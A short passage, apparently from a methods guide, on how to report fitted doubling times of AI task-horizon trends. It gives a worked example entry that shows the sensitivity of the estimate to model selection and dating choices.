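- **Suite version:** TH1, TH1.1 or a stitched series, together with the day of download, which shows whether the values include the March 2026 correction.
- **Range:** the doubling times under other reasonable choices, each with the choice that produced it, alongside the statistical interval.

For the six-model example, the entry could read: "The fitted doubling time is 115 days, based on TH1 values published by January 2026 for six models released between 13 May 2024 and 16 April 2025, excluding o1-preview. The textbook 95% interval is 90 to 158 days. Dating o3 by its preview gives 104 days, adding Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gives 127, and starting the fit with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 gives 147."
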